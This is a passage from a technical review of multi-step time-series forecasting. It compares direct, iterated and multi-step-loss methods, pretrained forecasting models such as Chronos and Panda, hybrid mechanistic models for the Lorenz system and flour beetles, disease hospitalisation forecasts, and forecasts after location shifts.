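The best coefficient for two steps is larger. The value two steps ahead is 0.5 times the next value plus 0.3 times the present one, plus noise. The best guess of the next value is 0.714 times the present one, so the coefficient should be 0.5 × 0.714 + 0.3, or 0.657. With enough data, direct regression estimates this coefficient accurately. Squaring 0.714 gives 0.51 instead, because the one-step model omits the second lag and applying it twice does not give the best two-step forecast.

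The variance of the series is 2.24, so the wrong coefficient adds 2.24 × (0.657 − 0.510)², or 0.048, to the mean squared error. The table gives the errors at several horizons with unlimited data.

| Steps ahead | Correct two-lag model | Direct, one lag | Iterated, one lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 1.099 | 1.099 |
| 2 | 1.250 | 1.275 | 1.323 |
| 5 | 1.876 | 1.890 | 1.990 |
| 10 | 2.169 | 2.172 | 2.219 |

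The direct forecast's advantage peaks at five steps and has halved by ten, because both forecasts return to the long-run average.

Training the one-lag model on its total error over one and two steps gives a coefficient of 0.783. Its error is 1.110 at one step and 1.279 at two. This makes the one-step forecast slightly less accurate but removes most of the excess error at two steps. If only the two-step forecast mattered, the best coefficient would be 0.811. Its square, 0.657, is the coefficient of the direct two-step model, so the two models would give the same forecast.

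### When the one-step model is right

These figures assume unlimited data. Somalwar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Efficiency of Single- and Multi-step Models for Forecasting and Control*, worked out how the methods compare when a forecaster must learn a linear system's coefficients from a record of n observations. Their forecasts use only the latest measurement and any known inputs to the system.

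In their first setting, the latest measurement fully describes the state, so the one-step model has the right form. Estimation error is then smallest for the iterated forecast and largest for the direct one, with the multi-step loss in between. The simplest case is a single variable with this equation:

x(t) = a x(t−1) + noise of variance 1

For two steps ahead, their formulas give an estimation error of about 4a²/n for the iterated forecast and (1 + 3a²)/n for the direct one. The table shows these errors and those for five steps ahead, all multiplied by n.

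| a | Steps ahead | Iterated | Direct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.00 | 1.75 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.10 | 2.21 |
| 0.9 | 2 | 3.24 | 3.43 |
| 0.9 | 5 | 10.76 | 14.30 |

The contrast is greatest when a is 0.5 and the forecast is for five steps ahead. The right multiplier is then 0.5⁵, or about 0.03. An iterated forecaster who badly overestimates a as 0.6 still gets about 0.08, because raising the estimate to the fifth power makes almost any error small. A direct forecaster has to estimate 0.03 from pairs of values five steps apart, without using the fact that the same rule applies at every step. The noise from all five steps hides most of the connection between those values.

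Training on a multi-step loss falls between the other two methods because the forecaster still repeats a one-step model, but the fitting criterion includes noise from several steps.

The gap between iterated and direct forecasts widens with the horizon. For a single variable, the gap disappears as *a* approaches 1, but with several variables it remains as long as some part of the system settles faster.

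### When part of the state is hidden

In their second setting, Somalwar and colleagues hide part of the state and add measurement noise. The latest measurement is then not enough for the best possible forecast, but the forecaster assumes it is. Their paper uses "misspecification" only for this mistake, which is misspecification in the narrow sense.

The methods rank in the opposite order on structural error summed over all horizons. A direct forecaster can choose any coefficient for each horizon. A forecaster who trains on a multi-step loss must use the coefficients c, c², c³ and so on, but can choose the c that works best overall. An iterated forecaster must use the c that is best for one step. Each method has fewer options than the one before it, so its smallest achievable total error cannot be lower. In the two-lag example, the errors at one and two steps add up to 2.374 for direct forecasts,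 2.389 for the multi-step loss and 2.422 for iterated forecasts.

The penalty for iterating can be much larger than this. One of their examples has two variables:

u(t) = 0.9 u(t−1) + v(t−1) + noise

v(t) = 0.9 v(t−1) + noise

The forecaster sees only u, with measurement error, and all the noises have variance 1. The system's largest eigenvalue, the factor by which its slowest-fading pattern shrinks at each step, is 0.9, so any disturbance eventually fades by about 10% per step. But the one-step regression gives a coefficient of 0.99, which wrongly implies that disturbances barely fade. This happens because the hidden variable v keeps pushing u in the same direction for many steps, so u changes little from one step to the next.

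The next table gives the number by which each method multiplies the latest measurement, and the resulting mean squared error as a percentage of the variance of the measurements. Always forecasting the long-run average would give an error of 100%.

| Steps ahead | Direct multiplier | Iterated multiplier | Direct error | Iterated error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 2 | 2 |
| 10 | 0.70 | 0.89 | 50 | 54 |
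| 20 | 0.37 | 0.80 | 86 | 105 |
| 50 | 0.03 | 0.57 | 100 | 129 |

The model looks excellent one step ahead, but twenty steps ahead its forecasts are worse than simply predicting the average. Imposing a unit root on a stable series harms forecasts in a similar way.

Somalwar and colleagues confirmed both orderings in simulations of other two-variable systems, with forecasts up to five steps ahead and as many as 3,000 observations. Both orderings also appeared in a nonlinear system with 300 observations and forecasts 5 to 25 steps ahead. They also used the forecasts to control a partly hidden system, and in one case only the controller that relied on direct forecasts kept it stable.

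Their restriction to the latest measurement makes direct forecasts look more necessary than they usually are. A forecaster who suspects a hidden variable can address the cause of the error by adding earlier measurements to the one-step model or using a filter. If the forecaster can't do this, or doesn't know that a variable is hidden, the direct forecast offers some protection.

### Nonlinear models

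The argument about fewer options assumes the model is linear. Repeating a linear rule gives another linear rule, which a direct linear regression could also find, but repeating a nonlinear rule can produce a more complicated function than the direct model can represent. *Epistemic Error Decomposition for Multi-step Time Series Forecasting* (2025) concludes that iterating can reduce structural error as well as increase estimation error, depending on the data and how nonlinear the system is.

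The logistic map with r = 4 is an extreme example. The next population is a quadratic function of the present one, so a quadratic one-step model is exactly right, and applying it twice gives a perfect two-step forecast from a known population. But the two-step relationship is a polynomial of degree four. Even with unlimited data and no noise, the best quadratic fit to populations two steps apart is a constant 0.5, so the direct forecast is no better than the long-run average.

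A direct model has to be flexible enough for its own horizon. In a chaotic system, the function it must learn becomes more complicated with each additional step, so longer horizons require more data.

### A test on 170 economic series

Marcellino, Stock and Watson (2006), in *A comparison of direct and iterated multistep AR methods*, tested both methods on 170 monthly US series from 1959 to 2002, including output, employment, interest rates and prices. They made forecasts 3, 6, 12 and 24 months ahead from 1979 onwards, each time fitting the models only to earlier data. The models were autoregressions with 4 lags, 12 lags, or a number up to 12 chosen by AIC or by BIC, which usually keeps fewer lags than AIC.

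The smallest error came from one of the four iterated versions for 70% of the series at 3 months and 81% at 24 months, counting ties. The table shows the average change in mean squared error from replacing iterated forecasts with direct ones while keeping the same method of choosing lags.

| Series | Lags | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 170 | AIC | 0 | +1% | +2% | +9% |
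| All 170 | BIC | −2% | −3% | −1% | +5% |
| 135 series other than prices, wages and money | BIC | 0 | 0 | +3% | +7% |
| 35 series for prices, wages and money | BIC | −7% | −14% | −14% | −4% |
| 35 series for prices, wages and money | 12 | 0 | +1% | 0 | +4% |

Direct forecasts became less attractive as the horizon grew, even though a one-step model has more opportunities to go wrong over 24 months. In a stable system, as in the two-lag example, the harm from iterating a wrong model eventually fades, but the estimation error of a direct forecast does not. With a = 0.5, that error stays at about 2.2/n at long horizons, while the estimation error of the iterated forecast falls almost to zero.

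The short models were wrong, but this rarely made the forecasts much worse. With four lags, direct forecasts reduced the average squared error by only 1% at three months. Marcellino and colleagues simulated data from four-lag models, for which the iterated method is ideal, and found that a reduction this large would occur by chance less than 0.5% of the time, which is strong evidence of misspecification.

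Prices, wages and money were different because their old values stay informative for a long time. Marcellino and colleagues found that the eight price and wage series for which direct forecasts helped most all had large moving-average coefficients, such as 0.93 for construction wages. With that coefficient, the weights on past values in the ideal autoregression shrink by only about 7% with each additional month of lag, so a model with few lags leaves out much of the useful history.

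Adding lags helped these series more than switching to direct forecasts. An iterated model with 12 lags had about 20% less squared error at 6 and 12 months than an iterated model with 4 lags. A direct model with 4 lags reduced the error by only 10% to 13%. Across all 170 series, iterated forecasts with lags chosen by AIC had the lowest average error or tied for it at every horizon.

The number of series makes this evidence look stronger than it is, because many of the series rise and fall with the same business cycles and the 24 years of forecasts contain only 12 separate two-year periods. Still, Marcellino and colleagues found much the same pattern when they forecast from 2,000 randomly chosen pairs of series.

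### How scarce data reconciles theory and evidence

Theorists had expected direct forecasts to do better because simple autoregressions are rarely correct. That argument accounts for misspecification but not for estimation error, which also matters when the record is short. Ten years of monthly data contain 40 separate three-month periods but only five separate two-year periods. A direct 24-month regression can use overlapping periods, but these repeat much of the same information.

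Pesaran, Pick and Timmermann (2010), in *Variable Selection, Estimation and Inference for Multi-period Forecasting Problems*, varied the amount of data in simulations. In one design, the third of three background factors influences the second, the second influences the first, and the first influences the variable of interest. A forecaster who chooses predictors for their value one step ahead may drop the second and third factors, although both help at longer horizons, so this design should favour direct forecasts. The table compares the mean squared errors of direct and iterated forecasts when the variable was highly predictable and the predictors were selected using AIC.

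| Observations | 3 steps | 6 steps | 12 steps | 24 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | −1% | +10% | +15% | +26% |
| 120 | −6% | +2% | +5% | +7% |
| 240 | −10% | 0 | +3% | +3% |

Even here, direct forecasts clearly beat iterated ones only at three steps. More data helped direct forecasts at every horizon. Pesaran and colleagues concluded that direct forecasts do better only when misspecification is quite large.

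They also repeated the test on the 170 economic series, fitting each model to only the latest 10 or 20 years. With lags chosen by AIC, direct 24-month forecasts had 21% more squared error than iterated ones when the models used 10 years of data, and 9% more when they used 20. At three and six months, the two methods tied once they had 20 years of data. With lags chosen by BIC and 20 years of data, direct forecasts had 4% to 9% less error at every horizon. An iterated model with few lags is more likely to omit something important, and with 20 years of data, direct forecasts can correct for the omission with less estimation error.

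Pesaran and colleagues attribute the success of iterated forecasts to their small squared bias. For the iterated AIC forecasts with 10 years of data, squared bias made up 1% of the mean squared error at three months and 9% at 24 months. But bias in real forecasts normally means the average forecast error, which would not reveal a missing lag. The one-lag model in the two-lag example has an average forecast error of zero at every horizon, yet its structural error is about 10% at one step. The effect of changing the record length is therefore better evidence for their explanation.

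### Ensembles of direct forecasts

Łapiński and Ziółkowski (2025), in *Ensembled Direct Multi-Step forecasting methodology with comparison on macroeconomic and financial data*, report a much larger advantage for a method they call direct. It uses an ensemble, a weighted average of predictions from several models, ranging from simple growth rates and regressions to a neural network. Models with smaller recent errors get more weight. On a range of economic and financial data, the method reduced the average percentage error by about a third compared with an ensemble of iterated forecasts.

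Their method adds the ensemble's own predictions to the data and refits the models at only two points, such as after the first and fifth years, and iterates between them. It is not direct in the usual sense, because none of the models is fitted to actual outcomes several years ahead. Łapiński and Ziółkowski also left out series so irregular that the models fitted them very badly. The reported gain may be a reason to try refitting an ensemble this way, but it is weak evidence about whether separate regressions for each horizon would do better than iterated forecasts.

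### How far ahead to train

A forecaster who trains on a multi-step loss has to decide how many steps to include. *Temporal horizons in forecasting* (Vilimelis Aceituno, Miller and colleagues, 2025) finds that neither one step nor the full horizon of the final forecast is usually best for neural networks that forecast by repeating a one-step model.

Their theory describes two opposing effects. The first favours long training horizons, because a model that predicts well over many steps must also predict the early steps reasonably well, while a model that is excellent at one step can become very inaccurate later. In a chaotic system, the penalty for training on too short a horizon, relative to the penalty for training on too long a horizon, can grow exponentially with the difference between the two horizons. In a system that repeats a regular cycle, this relative penalty grows in proportion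 to the difference.

Longer training horizons also make the network harder to fit. The number of times the error rises and falls between two reasonably good settings of the network grows with the horizon, again exponentially in chaotic systems and proportionally in cycles. The same difficulty made the logistic map's likelihood jagged, and Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues cite Pisarenko and Sornette's use of short pieces of data as an earlier response to it. Hartig and Dormann cut their record into pieces of five counts, which amounts to a training horizon of four steps.

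In simulations of four systems, including the Lorenz equations and a double pendulum, the forecast error first fell and then rose as the training horizon grew. The best training horizon rarely matched the forecast horizon. Tests on a detailed climate simulation, measured sea surface temperatures and Amazon's share price gave similar results for forecasts five steps ahead, and in all three the best training horizon was longer than one step. The results matched the details of the theory less well. For example, a quantity that the theory predicts will grow exponentially in chaotic systems grew only linearly in a chaotic food web.

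The best horizon also depends on computing time, because longer training can cope with the more jagged error surface that a longer horizon produces. A quick trial run may therefore suggest too short a horizon for the final training. Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues tried starting with one step and gradually adding more while making smaller adjustments to the network. This did better than one-step training on the simulated systems, and it beat the best fixed horizon for the regular cycle but not for the more chaotic systems.

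Their theory assumes a deterministic, fully observed system and plenty of data. Noise limits how many steps are worth including, since a model can't learn from outcomes that are mostly random. If the equations are known exactly and the data contain no noise, the shortest horizon is best, because the true parameters give zero error at every horizon and are easiest to find with a one-step horizon.

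### Choosing a method

For most short economic series, the best starting point is to iterate a one-step model with enough lags, using AIC rather than BIC to choose the number of lags. Before switching to direct forecasts, the forecaster should look for what the one-step model leaves out.

Comparing the two methods' coefficients can help detect a missing lag. In the two-lag example, the direct two-step coefficient is 0.657 and the square of the one-step coefficient is 0.510. If the one-lag model were right, these numbers would typically differ by only about 0.05 by chance with 100 observations, so a gap of 0.147 would be fairly clear evidence of a missing lag. Adding the lag then gives better forecasts than either one-lag method, if the series is long enough to estimate its coefficient.

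Direct forecasts are worth trying when the forecaster cannot fix the one-step model, perhaps because an important variable is hidden and its effects last too long for a few lags to capture. The record should also contain many separate periods as long as the horizon, and the direct model must be flexible enough to represent the relationship at that horizon. Direct forecasts may also help when a model's parameters adapt to each new observation. *Correcting for Misspecification in Parameter Dynamics to Improve Forecast Accuracy* notes that such models can do very well one step ahead but are hard to extend over several periods if the forecaster has misjudged how the parameters change. The paper approximates the missing updates rather than forecasting directly, and tests this approach on sales of new brands.

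Training on a multi-step loss suits a flexible nonlinear model that has to cover many horizons. The forecaster can start with one step and add more as long as forecasts of held-back data keep improving. That test should use the horizon that matters for the decision. In the system with the hidden variable, the iterated and direct forecasts are identical at one step, but at twenty steps only the iterated one is worse than the average.

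## Which findings hold for other kinds of forecaster

Bornn and colleagues tested two filters and one learning method on the Lorenz equations, but they suggest that many of their lessons apply to knowledge-based and data-based forecasters in general. Their experiment alone cannot show this, because other methods may fail for other reasons. The claim is easier to check as four separate propositions:

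- Correct knowledge of a system gives better forecasts than historical data.
- Wrong knowledge gives worse forecasts than historical data, if there is enough data.
- When the record is short, methods with more built-in assumptions do better.
- The best method depends on the horizon.

Later research on neural networks, hybrid models, financial volatility and disease provides evidence on all four, although most of it had other aims.

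### Networks trained on other systems

The support vector machine in the Lorenz experiment learned from past values of the system it had to forecast. A pretrained time-series model instead learns in advance from a large collection of other series, such as weather, energy use and retail sales. The user then supplies a run of values from a new series, called the context, and the model predicts the values that follow without further training. Researchers call this zero-shot forecasting.

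In *Zero-Shot Forecasting of Chaotic Systems*, Zhang and Gilpin (2024) tested the idea on 135 chaotic systems, with 20 starting states for each. They measured time in units of the Lyapunov time, 1/λ, over which a small error grows about 2.7-fold. Every forecaster received 512 values, covering 17 Lyapunov times, and predicted the next 300, covering 10.

Zhang and Gilpin used Chronos as their pretrained model. It rounds values to a fixed set of levels and predicts the next level much as a language model predicts the next word. Chronos was trained on about 100 billion observations, none of them from systems like these. The models they compared it with, which included recurrent neural networks and a small transformer, were trained only on the 512 values and tuned separately for each system.

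The three largest versions of Chronos stayed accurate for longer than every rival except NBEATS, another neural network. Their forecasts typically lasted up to about one Lyapunov time. Some of the rivals can forecast much further ahead when given longer records, but Chronos accepts at most 512 values, so its advantage over them is limited to short records.

This supports the proposition about short records and extends it, because Chronos learned useful assumptions from unrelated series, whereas Bornn and colleagues' filters got theirs from physics. The experiment is not evidence against using correct equations, since none of the forecasters had them. The data contained no noise, so someone who knew the equations and the values of all the variables could have predicted the whole test period.

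Much of Chronos's success seems to come from copying earlier parts of its context. Zhang and Gilpin call this context parroting, and it closely resembles analog forecasting. They compared the last 30 values of each context with earlier stretches of it. Forecasts were more accurate when the context contained a close match, and this link was stronger for Chronos than for NBEATS.

Copying also helps to explain why the forecasts still looked realistic after they had diverged from the true path. A forecast built from stretches of the real record keeps the shape of the attractor, the system's long-run set of states. But when Zhang and Gilpin shuffled blocks of a long context, Chronos still forecast better than it did from a short context in the right order, so it had apparently also learned how often different values and short sequences occur.

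### Training on chaos

In *Panda*, Lai, Bao and Gilpin (2025) trained a model only on chaotic systems. They started with 129 known systems, altered their parameters at random and combined them in pairs so that one system drove the other. After discarding combinations that were not chaotic, they had about 20,000 systems for training. They tested the model on 9,300 others, all derived from 20 original systems that they had kept out of the training data.

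Panda had smaller errors than Chronos and several other pretrained models, including a version of Chronos that Lai and colleagues had trained further on the same chaotic systems. It also beat that version on recordings of a double pendulum, crawling worms and electronic circuits. The recordings are important evidence because the simulated test systems were generated in the same way as the training systems, which may make the simulated tests unusually easy for Panda.

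Lai and colleagues also varied the number of training systems while keeping the total amount of data fixed. The training sets ranged from about 20,000 systems with one starting state each to 156 systems with 128 starting states each. The model's errors on new systems fell as the number of training systems rose. In the Lorenz experiment, a longer record of the same system improved the forecasts. For a pretrained model, variety among the training systems also matters, and the forecaster can obtain it by simulation without observing the target system for longer.

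Panda lost part of its lead at long horizons. The table shows the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the distribution of states in its forecasts and the true distribution. Lower values are better.

| Values forecast | Panda | Chronos with extra training |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 3.93 | 4.72 |
| 1,024 | 4.72 | 5.09 |
| 2,048 | 5.63 | 5.62 |
| 3,584 | 6.39 | 6.05 |

The results varied widely between systems, with standard deviations of about 3.5 to 5.5, so the averages are a poor guide to any particular system. On a second measure, which compares the strength of fast and slow oscillations, Panda stayed ahead at every length.

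Panda was trained for accuracy over a short horizon, and its long forecasts eventually drift to the average. This helps keep its RMSE low, but the forecasts no longer show how often extreme states occur. Chronos avoids the drift by repeating patterns from the context.

DynaMix, which Hemmer and Durstewitz published in 2025, combines several recurrent neural networks instead of using a transformer. It had larger short-range errors than Panda, but Lai and colleagues acknowledge that it captures the long-run shape of an attractor better than transformer models do. They left DynaMix out of their main long-run comparison because their set-up differed from the one its designers had used.

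*Can Transformers predict system collapse in dynamical systems?* (2026) tested Panda on a food-chain model that can collapse. Panda predicted several cycles accurately whether or not the system was heading for collapse, but over longer periods it could not reproduce the attractor or reliably detect the collapse. An ecologist might trust its forecast of the next few cycles but should not treat a steady long-range forecast as evidence that the population is safe.

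### Long records of volatility

Forecasts of financial volatility, the size of price movements, can be tested on much longer records. *Forecasting Realized Volatility with Time Series Foundation Models* (Brini, 2026) compared nine pretrained models with eight econometric ones on 40 US stocks, five currency pairs and five futures contracts. The forecasts were for 1, 5 and 22 trading days ahead.

The main econometric benchmark, Log-HAR, predicts the logarithm of volatility from its recent daily, weekly and monthly levels, with only three weights and a constant to estimate. Six of the nine pretrained models did not beat it at any of the three horizons, and only Tiny Time Mixers (TTM), the smallest, beat it at all of them. One day ahead, TTM's average loss was 1.6% lower than Log-HAR's, while the worst pretrained model's was 53.5% higher.

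Brini measured accuracy with the QLIKE loss. If R is the actual variance divided by the forecast variance, the loss is

R − ln(R) − 1

QLIKE penalizes a forecast that is too low more than one that is too high by the same amount. If the actual variance is 1, a forecast of 0.5 has a loss of 0.31 and a forecast of 1.5 has a loss of 0.07, although both have a squared error of 0.25. Several pretrained models forecast lower variances than Log-HAR. They beat it on squared error but not on QLIKE, so the ranking depended on the measure.

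TTM's advantage also came mostly from the average level of its forecasts. When Brini corrected the level of every model's forecasts, the advantage disappeared for one-day and five-day forecasts. Even without this correction, it was worth only a few hundredths of a percent a year, before trading costs, to an investor aiming for constant volatility.

Pretraining gained so little partly because each stock had a long record, with 2,786 days of data. By the earlier 1/n rule, estimating four coefficients from 2,000 days adds only about 0.2% to the squared error, so pretraining had almost no estimation error to remove. A pretrained model could still have forecast better by capturing patterns that Log-HAR omits, but most of the nine did not capture enough of them. Brini cites a similar result for macroeconomic series, where pretrained models were not yet a clear replacement for standard ones.

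Because TTM and Log-HAR made different errors, the plain average of their forecasts was as accurate as the best single model. Under a statistical test, the average was among the best models for at least 98% of the assets at every horizon. Using the average also removes the need to decide in advance which kind of forecaster suits each asset.

### Replacing only some of the equations

A forecaster can also combine equations and records within one model, as Hamilton, Lloyd and Flores did in *Hybrid Modeling and Prediction of Dynamical Systems*. On the Lorenz system, they kept these two equations:

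dx/dt = σ(y − x)

dz/dt = xy − bz

They predicted y by finding the 20 past runs of ten values that most resembled the latest run and averaging the values that followed. An unscented Kalman filter then estimated the state, σ and b, using the predicted y wherever y appeared in the two equations. The hybrid did not need r, which appears only in the missing equation.

Hamilton and colleagues compared this hybrid with a filter that had all three correct equations and with a method that used only past data. Each method learned from the same 500 noisy observations of x, y and z, so the comparison is fairer than the one by Bornn and colleagues.

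The filters started from random parameter values. An uncertainty of 80% means the standard deviation of the starting value was 80% of the true value. The table gives the average estimates over 500 simulations, with their standard deviations.

| Method | Starting uncertainty | Estimate of σ (true value 10) | Estimate of b (true value 2.67) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three equations | 80% | 8.03 ± 4.81 | 1.61 ± 1.34 |
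| All three equations | 50% | 9.84 ± 3.06 | 2.20 ± 0.98 |
| All three equations | 20% | 10.06 ± 0.95 | 2.63 ± 0.19 |
| Hybrid | 80% | 9.77 ± 0.75 | 2.58 ± 0.11 |

With 80% uncertainty in the parameters, forecasts from the complete equations were very poor, and the hybrid did better than either alternative over short horizons. With 50% uncertainty, the complete equations still gave worse forecasts than a hybrid that started with 80%. They did better only when the uncertainty was 20%. Correct equations therefore don't guarantee the best forecast if the forecaster knows the parameters poorly.

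The runs with the most uncertain starting values may exaggerate the problem. A normal distribution with a standard deviation of 80% of its mean gives a negative value about one time in ten, so more than a quarter of the runs with three unknown parameters should have started with at least one negative value, which is physically impossible. A few failed runs can dominate an average error, as they did when Bornn and colleagues tested starting values.

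The hybrid improved on the data-based method only for the variables it modelled with equations. It predicted y from past data alone, as the data-based method did, so its forecasts of y were about as good.

Hamilton and colleagues simulated a network of three neurons and wanted to predict only one of them. The complete model had 15 unknown parameters, nine for the neurons and six for the possible connections between them. Their hybrid kept the equations for that neuron and predicted the other two from data, which left five unknown parameters. With 80% uncertainty, the hybrid again forecast better than both the complete model and the data-based method. With 50% uncertainty, the complete model matched the hybrid for the first 2 of the 8 milliseconds.

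### Flour beetles

Hamilton and colleagues also tested the hybrid on 21 laboratory populations of flour beetles, using equations for pupae and adults but predicting larvae from past data. In these populations, adults eat pupae, and both adults and larvae eat larvae. Researchers had counted larvae, pupae and adults every two weeks for 82 weeks. Hamilton and colleagues fitted the methods to the first 37 counts and predicted the last four.

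The hybrid beat the complete model by a wide margin with 80% uncertainty in the parameters, but the two did about equally well with 50% uncertainty. The hybrid beat the data-based method only when forecasting pupae one step ahead and adults two steps ahead.

The life cycle suggests why the advantage ended there. Larvae become pupae after one step, and the model's equation for this is

pupae next time = larvae now × (1 − death rate)

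With the model's estimated death rate of 0.21, 100 larvae become 79 pupae. The larvae already counted therefore determine the pupae one step ahead and help determine the adults two steps ahead. Beyond two steps, the equations depend on larvae that the hybrid has to predict from past data, so the hybrid loses most of its extra information.

These starting values gave the equations some help because Hamilton and colleagues centred them on estimates from an earlier fit to the same experiments. That fit probably included the counts they later tried to predict. A forecaster with a new population would not have such good information.

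In *Forecasting and uncertainty quantification using a hybrid of mechanistic and non-mechanistic models*, Lagergren, Reeder and colleagues returned to the same populations with a different fitting method. They found starting values by least squares instead of choosing them at random, then used Bayesian estimation. They added 20% counting errors, fitted the models to 32 counts and predicted the last nine.

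This time the complete model beat the data-based method for larvae up to six steps ahead. For pupae, the data-based method was more accurate at the first step, but the complete model was more accurate at steps three to six. At least one hybrid beat both methods over the first two or three steps, and then did about as well as the complete model. But there were six possible hybrids, and choosing the best one after seeing the errors makes hybrids look better than they would to someone who had to choose beforehand.

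The complete model has seven quantities to estimate, including the three starting populations, while the simplest hybrid has one. Lagergren and colleagues found that the counts were often not enough to separate the effects of the complete model's parameters. For example, a higher birth rate can produce much the same counts as a larger starting population. Most of the difficulty came from the equation for larvae, and replacing it removed the parameters that were hardest to identify from the data.

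Once the fitting procedure had sensible starting values, the simplified beetle model often forecast real populations better than methods that worked directly from past data. This is a reason not to blame poor forecasts on approximate equations too quickly. As in the dispute over population models, the estimation method mattered as much as the choice between equations and data.

### Fourteen models on 324 outbreaks

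Disease forecasters have equations for how infections spread, but outbreaks rarely follow them closely, and there is little data early on. Béchade, Lundh and Gerlee (2026), in *Evaluation of respiratory disease hospitalisation forecasts using synthetic outbreak data*, compared 14 models on 324 outbreaks, simulated by tracking a million individuals and their contacts. They varied four properties of the disease, such as how often infections became severe, and used four patterns of public movement, including sudden lockdowns.

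Seven of the models were mechanistic. In the simplest, susceptible people become infectious, then recover or enter hospital, at constant rates. The other models were autoregressions, exponential curves and a baseline that repeats the average of the past week. All the models predicted the number of people in hospital 7 and 14 days ahead.

Every model was best for some forecasts and worst for others. A vector autoregression, which uses past infections and movement as well as hospital numbers, had the best average rank for 7-day forecasts. It did especially well when infections were spreading fast but much worse when transmission was low. A mechanistic model that includes movement data did best when transmission was minimal, but seven other models beat it when transmission was high.

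The next table gives the average percentage error for some of the models, leaving out each model's worst 5% of forecasts. The last two columns come from a second test on Covid-19 hospital numbers from five countries in 2020.

| Model | Simulated, 7 days | Simulated, 14 days | Covid-19, 7 days | Covid-19, 14 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the past week | 55 | 100 | 26 | 38 |
| Exponential curve | 17 | 39 | 22 | 49 |
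| Vector autoregression | 31 | 110 | 22 | 44 |
| Regression on the past 20 days | 76 | 545 | 21 | 90 |
| The same, with weights kept small | 47 | 312 | 16 | 51 |
| Mechanistic, fixed recovery times | 27 | 50 | 27 | 48 |
| Mechanistic, estimated recovery times | 33 | 54 | 21 | 48 |

The two regressions on the past 20 days use the same inputs, but one also assumes that the weights are probably small. This assumption reduced the error in all four columns. When records are short, extra assumptions can therefore improve forecasts even if they have nothing to do with the mechanism of the disease.

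In the simulated outbreaks, every mechanistic model had a better average rank when forecasting 14 days ahead than 7, while the four autoregressions that estimate weights from the data all ranked worse. Béchade and colleagues attribute this to the way mechanistic models represent transmission. The forecast horizon had a much weaker effect on the real Covid-19 data. The mechanistic models' average ranks for RMSE changed by no more than 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. Three of the four autoregressions still ranked worse at 14 days, but the vector autoregression ranked slightly better.

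Knowing more about the disease also helped less than one might expect. One mechanistic model used the simulator's standard recovery times, eight days for ordinary cases and 18 for severe ones. It did slightly better on some measures than a model that estimated both times, but worse on RMSE rank. In two-thirds of the outbreaks, Béchade and colleagues halved or doubled the recovery time for people without symptoms, so eight days was probably wrong for some outbreaks.

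A parameter's true value can also be a poor choice when the model is wrong, as in the earlier two-lag example. In a disease model, for example, an estimated recovery time may compensate for something the model leaves out, such as changes in behaviour.

The Covid-19 test was harder for almost every model. At 14 days, only one of the 14 models, a mechanistic one with an error of 31%, had a smaller percentage error than the baseline. The median of all the forecasts had a smaller error still, 27%, and calculating it didn't require data from earlier outbreaks to decide which model to trust. The median's error tended to be larger when the individual models disagreed more, with a correlation of about 0.5 in the simulated outbreaks, so disagreement is a useful but imperfect warning.

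### Meningococcal disease

Mechanistic models had a clearer advantage in forecasts of invasive meningococcal disease, a rare but severe infection caused by bacteria that many healthy people carry. *Inference of transmission dynamics and retrospective forecast of invasive meningococcal disease* (Cascante-Vega, Galanti and colleagues, 2023) compared three mechanistic models with an ARIMA model and a seasonal ARIMA model in predicting monthly US cases from 2006 to 2020. An ARIMA model is an ARMA model of the changes from one time step to the next.

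Of the three mechanistic models, one had no seasonal effect, one let the contact rate vary over the year, and one let the chance that a carrier becomes ill vary over the year. A filter updated each model every month. All three consistently beat the ARIMA models, whose forecast intervals were too wide. Their advantage stayed about the same from one to six months ahead, so a longer horizon does not always change the ranking.

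The three mechanistic models' point forecasts had almost equal average errors. The models make incompatible assumptions about the seasons, so at most one can be right, and a correct account of the seasonal mechanism cannot explain their shared success. The basic structure of carriers and cases may have helped, as may the monthly updates.

Cascante-Vega and colleagues based the length of the seasonal cycle on data from the whole study period, which a forecaster at the time would not have had. This probably had little effect, because the cycle was close to one year and the model without seasons also beat the ARIMA models. But the study covers one disease in one country, and its 14-year record contains only about 170 months. A data-based method with a much longer record might have done better.

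### When the process itself shifts

The comparisons so far mostly assume that the future will resemble the past. *Forecasting from Mis-specified Models in the Presence of Unanticipated Location Shifts* (Clements and Hendry, 2010) examines economic forecasts when that assumption fails. It argues that the main cause of repeated large errors is a location shift, a sudden change in the long-run average or trend.

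Suppose a series moves a fifth of the way back to its average at each step, with noise of variance 1. The average then falls from 100 to 80, but the forecaster still uses 100:

forecast = x + 0.2 × (100 − x)

Here x is the current value. The correct forecast now uses 80 instead of 100, so the model's forecasts are 0.2 × 20, or 4, too high on average. This error persists as the series settles at its new level. When x is 80, the model still predicts a rise to 84.

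Refitting the model helps only slowly. When the record has 100 values from before the shift and ten from after it, its average has moved less than a tenth of the way to its new value.

Clements and Hendry designed forecasts that recover faster by removing the long-run average from the equation. In this example, the change at each step is 0.2 times the gap between the average and the current value. Subtracting the equation for one step from the equation for the next cancels the average and leaves

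next change = 0.8 × last change

This differenced model needs no estimate of the average, so it still works after the average shifts. An even simpler rule predicts that the next change will equal the last one. For a series that returns to an average, a forecaster can also predict no change. The table compares these methods after the shift, except in the last column, which gives their mean squared error when the average stays constant.

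| Method | Average error, first forecast | Second forecast | Fifth forecast | Squared error without a shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| No change | 4.0 | 3.2 | 1.6 | 1.1 |
| Last change repeats | 4.0 | −0.8 | −0.4 | 2.4 |
| Differenced model | 4.0 | 0 | 0 | 2.0 |

None of the methods reduces the first error, because the forecaster issues the first forecast before the shift happens. The faster methods help from the second forecast onwards, because the latest change already includes the effects of the shift and of any variables that the original model leaves out, even if the forecaster doesn't know what caused the shift.

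The differenced model carries the latest random disturbance into its next forecast, which doubles the squared error when there is no shift. Whether differencing is the better choice depends on the size of the shift relative to the noise. If the noise had a variance of 25 instead of 1, the original model's squared error after the shift would be 16 + 25 = 41, while the differenced model's would settle at 50. The original model would then be the better choice, even though its forecasts were always too high.

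Differencing is also riskier at long horizons. If a series returns to an average, predicting no change wrongly imposes a unit root, which does more harm the further ahead one forecasts. These methods are therefore best for short-range forecasts soon after a shift.

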